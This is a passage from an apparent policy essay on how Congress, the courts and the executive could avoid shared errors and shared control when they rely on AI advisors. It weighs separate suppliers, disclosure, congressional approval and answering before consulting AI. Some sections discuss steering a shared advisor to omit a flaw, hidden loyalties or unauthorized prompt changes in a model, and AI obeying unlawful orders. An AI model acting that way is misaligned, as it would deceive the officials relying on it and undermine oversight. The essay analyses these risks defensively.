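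One of the hardest Colombian questions closely resembled the solvent case. Fourteen of the 15 models gave the wrong answer about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, probably because the ruling came too late to be in their training data. Switching to a new supplier would have fixed this only if its model was more up to date.

Models differ more in how they interpret a rule they can all see. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked six models to apply written rules to Korean customer-support conversations. In 36 cases, the customer only hinted at facts that would trigger an exception. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across the models. Most models gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so chance explains only part of the difference. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly found that five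 models differed in how broadly they tended to read 56 rules for AI systems' behaviour. If these results extend to statutes, a second supplier's model could show a judge that a word has two plausible meanings. It would be less likely to reveal an amendment that neither model had seen.

### Stronger forms of diversity

In the solvent case, using different sources of law would probably help more than using different suppliers. If the clerk's model searched a current copy of the statute while the agency's relied on its training data, only the clerk's would be likely to find the amendment. Separately compiled sources are most valuable when nobody knows where the gaps are, because once someone knows which source is out of date, both branches should use the better one.

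Giving the advisors different instructions is even cheaper. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy. Using a second model improved the correlation only somewhat more. A committee could tell its advisor to look for unlawful uses of power, while an agency told its own to look for practical problems. However, neither advisor could find an exemption that was missing from all the text they had processed.

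Making an advisor worse is an easy way to reduce the correlation between its errors and those of other advisors, but a branch needs an advisor whose mistakes are different, not simply more frequent. When Begin and colleagues told some copies to bet against the truth, their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest copies. Making a model's answers more random also reduced the correlation, from 0.85 at the lowest randomness setting to 0.21 at the highest, but accuracy fell from 71% to 62%.

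Suppliers could also train models to differ. In Begin and colleagues' tests, training one model to favour the kinds of answers raters prefer raised the correlation between its copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80. But the same kind of training raised a larger version's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so few buyers would want a model without it.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer can use one dataset to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Its results concern models that sort cases into two classes, not language models. Some mistakes depend on random choices the training program makes. If the same random choices also usually produce the same model even from different data, running the program several times with different random choices makes it much less likely that every resulting model fails on the same case.

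Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data does not remove them. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. A dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no cases from that group, and every model trained on it may then fail on them. With 5,000 cases, the chance falls to 0.7%. An exemption that few documents mention is this kind of gap. Different training methods might make models disagree more about familiar law, but they cannot supply a provision that is missing from all the training data.

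### Several advisors for one official

Each branch could also consult several systems. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in an online experiment each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, repeat offending or interest in a second date. For each prediction, they gave their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and could then change their answer. As advisors, Tsuchiya and Baba chose simple statistical models that were each right 70% of the time but often disagreed. GPT-4o wrote the explanations that came with the advice.

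Three advisors were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, participants' accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Three advisors brought no clear improvement on the repeat offending task, and five were not reliably better than one on any task.

People were more likely to give up correct answers when the advice against them was unanimous. In the income task, participants who were right kept their answer 60% of the time when two advisors agreed on a wrong answer and a third dissented, but 21% of the time when all three agreed on a wrong answer. In the task on repeat offending, the figures were 75% and 42%. Some participants said they felt pressure to go along with the majority, while others took repeated agreement as evidence. Treating agreement as evidence is sensible if the advisors are independent, but language models that learned from the same documents may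 all agree because they share a gap in their knowledge.

When five advisors split three to two, participants did no better after reading the advice than before, and some said that the conflicting advice confused them. The participants were not officials, and their advisors were probably more varied than three leading chatbots would be. Still, the results suggest that a clerk who consults three chatbots should treat their agreement as weak evidence and look closely at any dissent. The same caution applies between branches. A judge who learns that Congress's model and the court's model both produced favorable reviews of the solvent rule may stop looking for problems sooner than if only one had.

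### The cost of a weaker model

If the agencies already have the best model, a rule that every branch must use a different one leaves Congress and the courts with something worse. We can estimate the effect by putting Begin and colleagues' correlations into the formula for two models. If two offices used the same model and it missed 10% of flaws, both answers would miss a given flaw 7.1% of the time, compared with 4.6% if the offices used different models that each missed 10%. If the second office's model missed 20%, the rate would be 6.8%, which removes nearly all the benefit of using different models. If it missed 30%, the rate would be 8.5%, which is worse than if both offices shared the better model.

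Tests of real models have also found small or uncertain benefits. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of openly published models from the same family with pairs from different families. Under one method of reading the models' internal judgements, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the pair shared a family.

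Suppliers' leading models are often close in quality. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, all scored between 85.6% and 86.9%, too close for the test to separate them. Three branches could have each used a different one of these models without any branch getting a much weaker advisor. But the strongest models also tended to give the same answers as one another, even when different companies made them, so a branch that insists on quality will have less varied models to choose from. Congress and the courts already have fewer resources than the executive, and a rule that forced them to use weaker models would probably do more harm than the shared mistakes it prevented.

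### What separate suppliers can still protect

Separate suppliers protect much better against deliberate interference than against honest mistakes. If someone steers a shared advisor to miss a particular flaw, all three careful branches miss it 21.6% of the time. If each branch has its own supplier and the person can steer only one advisor, all three branches miss the flaw about 1.9% of the time, even if the other two advisors' honest mistakes have a correlation of 0.4.

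Different suppliers also make it harder for one decision to cut off everyone's advice. When the GSA withdrew Claude's $1 offer, all three branches lost it at once. If Congress had relied on another company under its own contract, it would have kept its advisor. Using different suppliers would also limit the effects of an unauthorized system prompt change or a hidden loyalty in one company's model to the branches using that model, at least until other companies' models develop the same problem.

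For their advice to be independent, the branches would need different underlying models, not just different product names. Officials would have to know which model answers their questions and learn when a company replaces it. Separate suppliers would also give little protection against an administration that is a large customer of every leading AI company and can pressure them all at once.

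## Which barriers between institutions would protect independent judgement?

Even if the branches used different suppliers, someone would still have to negotiate each contract, write each model's instructions and keep the records. An institutional firewall is a rule or technical barrier that keeps one branch's AI advice, settings and records out of another branch's control. No branch of the US government appears to have a complete firewall for AI, but Congress has several times set up a separate office so that a branch would no longer depend on the executive for administration or expert advice.

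### The courts' own administrators

For 150 years, executive departments handled the administration of the federal courts. The Treasury did so from 1789, the Interior Department from 1849 and the Justice Department from 1870, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Executive Role in Judicial Administration*. By 1922 the attorney general set the pay of court clerks, while his department argued the government's cases before the judges those clerks served.

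The Great Depression strained this arrangement. In 1932 Attorney General William Mitchell eliminated the courts' bailiffs, criers and messengers to save money. His successor, Homer Cummings, ordered a 25% cut in the courts' spending for 1934. Many judges wanted to ask Congress directly for money and new judgeships. Cummings supported them and argued that the courts' administration should not be "under the control of the chief litigant in the federal courts", a phrase that a later director of the courts' administration quoted to The Federal Lawyer (2009).

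*An Act to provide for the administration of the United States courts* (U.S. Congress, 1939) created the Administrative Office of the US Courts in August 1939. The Supreme Court chose the office's director, and the office bought the courts' equipment and audited their accounts. The Justice Department had to hand over its records of those audits. The president's budget office could comment on the courts' spending requests but had to pass them on unrevised.

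The separation was never complete. The GSA still provides the courthouses, and the Justice Department's Marshals Service guards them. But the Administrative Office now supplies the courts' information technology, so it could also buy and run AI systems for them.

Congress acted without proof that an attorney general had used this power to influence a ruling. The Federal Judicial Center notes that attorneys general generally avoided anything that looked like interference with judges. This precedent supports giving each branch control of its own AI contracts and records before anyone misuses them. It is less relevant to shared errors, because the judges did not get their legal research from the Justice Department.

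### Congress's own experts

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, after disputes over a supersonic airliner and missile defences in which members had relied heavily on the administration's experts. A board of 12 members of Congress, half from each party, oversaw it. In 1984 it published a study concluding that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles, which President Reagan wanted, was a very remote prospect. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year and which critics considered slow. The executive could not have closed the office, but Congress did so without repealing the law that had created it.

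The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has lasted longer. President Nixon had refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had approved, and Congress had no budget staff to match his. In 1974 Congress restricted such refusals and created the CBO, whose director the leaders of the two chambers appoint. Twenty years later, Democrats held both Congress and the White House, and rivalry between the branches tends to be weakest when one party controls both. The CBO's professional staff still estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, whereas the White House had forecast a saving of $59 billion.

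Congress has also relied on another branch's experts. By the early 1920s the Supreme Court could not keep up with its cases. Petitions asking it to hear a case had risen from 270 to 539 over the previous decade. Chief Justice William Howard Taft had three justices draft a bill that let the Court choose most of its own cases. *Separation of Powers and the Judiciary Act of 1925* (Sumrall, 2026) describes how the justices' testimony helped convince members of Congress that the bill was necessary and too complex for them to understand. Congress debated it little and seems not to have realized how much it would change the Court's role.

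Sumrall nevertheless considers the process productive. The justices knew their own workload, and Congress kept its authority over the Court. Members also knew whose advice they were taking, since people called the legislation the "Judges' Bill". In the solvent case, the committee aide gets the agency's reading of the statute from a chatbot, with nothing to show whose reading it is. The 1925 Act suggests that a branch can safely take another's advice if it knows the source and has someone of its own to work out what the advice leaves out.

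### Do separate institutions make separate errors?

The CBO's forecasts offer a rare chance to measure this, because the administration has forecast the same things for decades. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (Congressional Budget Office, 2023) compares both sets of forecasts with what happened. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high on average. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

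| Forecast | Average error: CBO | Average error: administration | Typical error: CBO | Typical error: administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, two years | About 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Economic growth, five years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Unemployment rate, two years | About 0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short-term interest rate, five years | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The Congressional Budget Office and the administration mostly made the same forecasting errors. Having separate staff and bosses did not help them foresee a pandemic, for example. When the office greatly overestimated something, the administration and private forecasters usually did too, because they all missed the same recessions, oil shocks and changes in productivity.

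However, the administration was more optimistic about growth, as one might expect because its forecasters work for the president. Over five years, this optimism explains nearly all of the CBO's advantage. If we correct each institution's forecasts for their average error, both have a typical error of about 1.1 points. Over two years, the same correction lowers the administration's typical error only from 1.5 to about 1.47 points, so consistent optimism explains little of the CBO's advantage. But the CBO overestimated interest rates by more than the administration did, on average.

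The CBO was evaluating its own forecasts here, though they are published and anyone can check them. An administration also usually assumes in its forecasts that Congress will adopt its policies, so part of its optimism may come from that assumption rather than from bias.

The gap between the White House's and the CBO's growth forecasts is now unusually wide. In *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (White House, 2026), the president's economists forecast growth of 3.0% a year over 11 years. The CBO expects about 1.8% in the long run, close to most outside forecasts, according to *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a nonprofit that campaigns for lower deficits. If both rates held for 11 years, the economy would be about 14% larger under the White House forecast than under the CBO's. Early results favour the CBO,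 as CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* found that growth and tax revenue had fallen well short of earlier projections by the president's Council of Economic Advisers.

A separately controlled AI advisor would probably bring a similar benefit. It could protect Congress from a slant that served the executive, but both branches' advisors would still miss an amendment that was absent from the documents they shared.

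### Contracts, settings and records

The simplest barrier is for each branch to buy its own AI. The courts have bought their own supplies since 1939, and each chamber of Congress chooses its own software. To avoid depending on a deal like the GSA's $1 offer for Claude, a branch could negotiate its own multi-year price and require the supplier to keep the current model available for, say, 12 months after any dispute.

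A branch that bought its AI tools separately would lose a bulk discount and need more lawyers' time. House offices spend so little on Claude that a discount hardly matters now, though it would if thousands of staff used expensive tools daily. Congress and the courts could negotiate together, but then a dispute over one contract could affect both. Separate purchasing also wouldn't correct a model's errors or stop the executive from putting pressure on the supplier.

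A branch with its own contract may still leave the supplier in charge of the system prompt and the chat records. The branch can take over both by running its own copy of the model. Institutions already do parts of this, as the House does with its Copilot filter. The 1939 transfer of audit papers is a precedent for moving records. The branch would have to pay for engineers and might get new models later than everyone else.

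Congress would also have to test each version of the model, because controlling the prompt doesn't let it control training. It could keep a confidential set of legal questions with known answers and ask them again whenever the supplier changed the model. This would probably catch a broad decline in quality, but a narrow omission is much harder to find. If someone had steered the model on one subject in 1,000, a test of 200 randomly chosen subjects would have an 18% chance of including it. The test would need about 3,000 subjects for a 95% chance. Testers would do better to focus on subjects where somebody has a motive to interfere, such as the powers of an agency under investigation.

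The branches should keep their test questions separate but share warnings about any flaws they find. If the courts discover that a model overlooks recent amendments, they should tell Congress, since withholding this would not protect either institution's independence.

### Disclosure of AI use

A disclosure rule would require officials to state which AI system they used for an official act and what they used it for. If the agency's public file on the solvent rule named the model and version, the judge's clerk could start the research with a different source. The factory owner's lawyers could ask the same model about the statute and look for what its answer left out. Disclosure would give people outside the branches a better chance of finding a shared error, though it wouldn't prevent one.

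Courts could tell the parties about any legal authority or fact that the AI raised and neither side had mentioned, and let them respond before the ruling. Publishing full chat records would expose officials' thinking, and losing parties might appeal over the use of AI rather than over the decision. A standard sentence saying that AI "may have assisted" would avoid both problems but would be useless.

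Judges have been more willing to require disclosure of AI use from lawyers than from themselves. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of Texas told lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. In their interim guidance, the federal courts only ask judges and staff to consider disclosing their own use.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) proposes a more informative record. An AI research tool usually searches a collection, ranks what it finds and gives the model only the top results. Niu would have the tool save three lists: the material it gave the model, the documents it found but ranked too low to include, and the passages it cut for lack of space. Niu compares such tools to the palace officials who carried documents to the emperors of Tang China and gained power by choosing which reports the emperor received first.

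In the solvent case, these lists would help if the tool had found the amendment and then dropped it. The clerk could see it among the rejected documents, unless there were hundreds of them. If the amendment was never in the collection, it would not appear on any list. The lists would also reveal a lot about a judge's research, so a court would have to guard them as carefully as the chat itself.

### A vote before the executive uses AI

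In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI proposes giving Congress a say before the executive adopts certain AI systems. The proposal is loosely modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system could do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of who runs the department. AI systems might also obey unlawful orders that soldiers or civil servants would resist.

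Congress would first ban AI by default in a few dangerous areas, perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. It would exempt testing and some simpler systems. To use AI in a banned area, the president would send Congress a description of the system, including its test results, its safeguards and who could use it. Congress could then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law allowing the system and specifying which later modifications were acceptable. Officials who deliberately broke the ban would face penalties.

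Under the proposal, the president would need a law passed by both chambers before starting to use AI in a given way, not just the Senate's consent, as the title suggests. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, whereas a nominee needs a simple majority. This would considerably change the balance between the branches, because today Congress has to pass a law, probably over a veto, to stop such a use. But Congress would first have to enact the ban itself, and a president could veto that too.

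O'Keefe accepts that Congress suffers from gridlock and lacks expertise, and proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staff. When the president's party controls Congress, the minority would still have its own experts to question a system that the majority wanted to approve. O'Keefe also thinks it unwise for Congress to depend on executive bodies such as the GSA's USAi service for information about AI. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that such an office would need support from both parties to survive.

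Nobody has tried this for AI, though O'Keefe points to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. The proposal targets abuse of power by the executive and would do little about shared advice. The environmental agency could write its solvent rule with any model, and the committee and the court could still consult the same one.

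### Publicly owned AI

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and companies. One of the many checks it lists is public AI infrastructure, similar to a public utility, so that governments and citizens would not depend entirely on systems that companies control.

A public model would reduce suppliers' power over all three branches, but someone in government would have to run it. If an executive department did, Congress and the courts would depend on the branch they are supposed to check, much as the courts did before 1939. If every branch used the same public model, all three would share its errors. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves warn that too much centralization creates single points of failure, and they want public, private and open-source development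 to compete.

It would be safer for a public body to train a model and publish it, so that each branch could run its own copy with its own settings and records. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus for anyone to download in September 2025, though they did not design it to keep branches of government apart. A public body would have to keep paying for new versions so that its model did not fall far behind commercial ones.

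### Judge first, then ask the AI

The proposal that is easiest to implement is to have officials write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to reduce shared errors, which the other firewalls barely affect.

The closest evidence comes from a method that keeps human and AI judgements separate. A person and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the usual one, in which one person decides after seeing the AI's advice. The comparison used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

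The separate method was more accurate than the usual method in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It gained because the AI was right 77% of the time and people who received its advice often ignored it. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who had not seen the AI's answer chose the same one 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, however, the separate method did about 12 points worse than the usual one. Advised people who disagreed with a wrong AI kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time.

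This test does not isolate the effect of judging first, because the method also brought in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and some of the gain may come from that. In the rearrest and deepfake data, the people who received advice had also recorded an answer first and could then revise it. They still did worse than the separate method, so recording an answer first cannot explain the method's whole advantage.

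People's reluctance to change a recorded answer may be useful for checks and balances, though. Suppose three careful branches, which each miss 20% of flaws on their own, record their answers before consulting a shared advisor that misses 10%, and then change them as rarely as these participants did. If the advisor misses a flaw, each branch misses it 36% of the time, either because it missed the flaw on its own (20%) or because it found the flaw and then switched to the advisor's answer (a fifth of 80%, or 16%). If the advisor finds the flaw, each branch misses it 13.2% of the time. Overall, all three branches miss the same flaw 0.67% of the time.

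The table compares this with other ways of working, assuming that different people make unrelated mistakes. In the last column, someone has steered the advisor so that it always misses the flaw.

| Each branch's method | People per question | One branch misses | All three miss | All three miss, advisor steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 1 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| One person who follows the shared advisor half the time | 1 | 15% | 2.25% | 21.6% |
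| One person who answers first, then sees the advice | 1 | 15.5% | 0.67% | 4.7% |
| Separate answers from a person and the AI, second person if they differ | 1.26 on average | 7.2% | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| Majority of three people, no AI | 2.32 on average | 10.4% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

On these numbers, answering first gives each branch almost the same benefit from the advisor and cuts joint misses by more than two thirds. Adding a second person when the answers differ makes each branch much more accurate. But neither method gives enough protection against steering, so the branches would still need separate control of prompts and records. Three people without AI are the safest against joint misses, though they need nearly twice as much staff time as the method with a second person. (The third person votes only if the first two disagree.)

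An official who has written one line may defer to a ten-page memo more easily than these participants deferred to a simple prediction. If so, answering first could help much less.

An earlier paper by the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the separate method with a majority vote of three people, using six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, world events and rearrest. The method beat the human majority by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more like each other's than like the AI's, so replacing one person with an AI made the answers more varied. The advantage shrinks as human and AI answers become more alike, which could happen if clerks learned to read statutes from the same model.

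In all six datasets, the AI alone was more accurate on average than the method that combined it with people. A court still can't leave people out, because the judge has to decide the case.

Berger and colleagues also found that people can adjust the method to suit how serious different errors are, by setting the AI to raise alarms more readily. In the three-branch model, suppose each branch investigated every flaw reported by its own reviewer or the AI, and the investigation always confirmed real flaws. All three branches would then miss only 0.08% of flaws. They would also spend more time on false alarms, which may be worthwhile for a rule that is hard to reverse.

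Neither paper tested judges or legislators. Both drew on the same set of deepfake videos, so their evidence is not entirely independent. Both also used questions with a known yes-or-no answer, whereas legal questions are often more open, and two people can agree on the outcome while relying on different provisions.

### How a court or committee could do it

A judge's chambers could adapt the method to a legal question that is likely to decide a case:

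1. One clerk reads the statute and both sides' briefs without AI, then writes down an answer, the provisions it depends on and how confident they are.
2. Someone else asks the AI the same question and saves its answer where the clerk can't see it.
3. The judge compares the two answers and the two lists of provisions.
4. If either differs, a second clerk who has seen neither answer researches the question. The judge then reads the disputed provisions and decides.

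Comparing the provisions listed by the first clerk and the AI is essential in the solvent case. If the clerk finds the amendment that the AI missed, the difference between their lists will prompt a closer look, even if both answers favour the agency. If the clerk also misses it, their agreement will falsely reassure the judge, and the briefs will be the best remaining protection.

A federal trial judge usually has only two or three clerks, so doing this for every question would be impractical. The judge could reserve it for cases where the government is a party and the meaning of a statute is in dispute. A date stamp would prove that the clerk answered first, but not that they thought about the question. A clerk in a hurry could type "rule seems lawful" and move on, though requiring a list of provisions would make that harder.

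A congressional committee has even less time, but its majority and minority staff already have different motives. Before a hearing, a lawyer for the majority could write down which parts of the statute the agency might have exceeded before asking the AI. If the answers differed, a lawyer for the minority could research the legal question separately. If the majority didn't want to reveal its plans for the hearing, the Congressional Research Service could do the research instead. Staff would not need these steps for a press release.

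The table sets the proposals against the three risks.

| Proposal | Shared errors | Shared control | Exposed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each branch buys its own AI | Little effect | Stops one branch from ending another's contract; the supplier keeps its power | Helps if the contract limits who can see the records |
| Separate system prompts, records and testing | Testing may find some gaps | Strong protection against changed prompts, weak against hidden training | Strong protection if the branch holds the records itself |
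| Disclosure of AI use | Helps outsiders find errors | May reveal interference, but doesn't prevent it | Increases exposure if it covers whole chats |
| Congress approves high-risk executive AI | Little effect | Limits the executive's own systems, not the advice other branches buy | Little effect |
| Publicly owned AI | Could increase them if all branches use one model | Reduces suppliers' power; may increase the executive's | Depends on who runs each branch's copy |
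| Officials record their own view first | Probably the most direct protection | Limits the damage from a steered advisor | Creates another sensitive record to protect |
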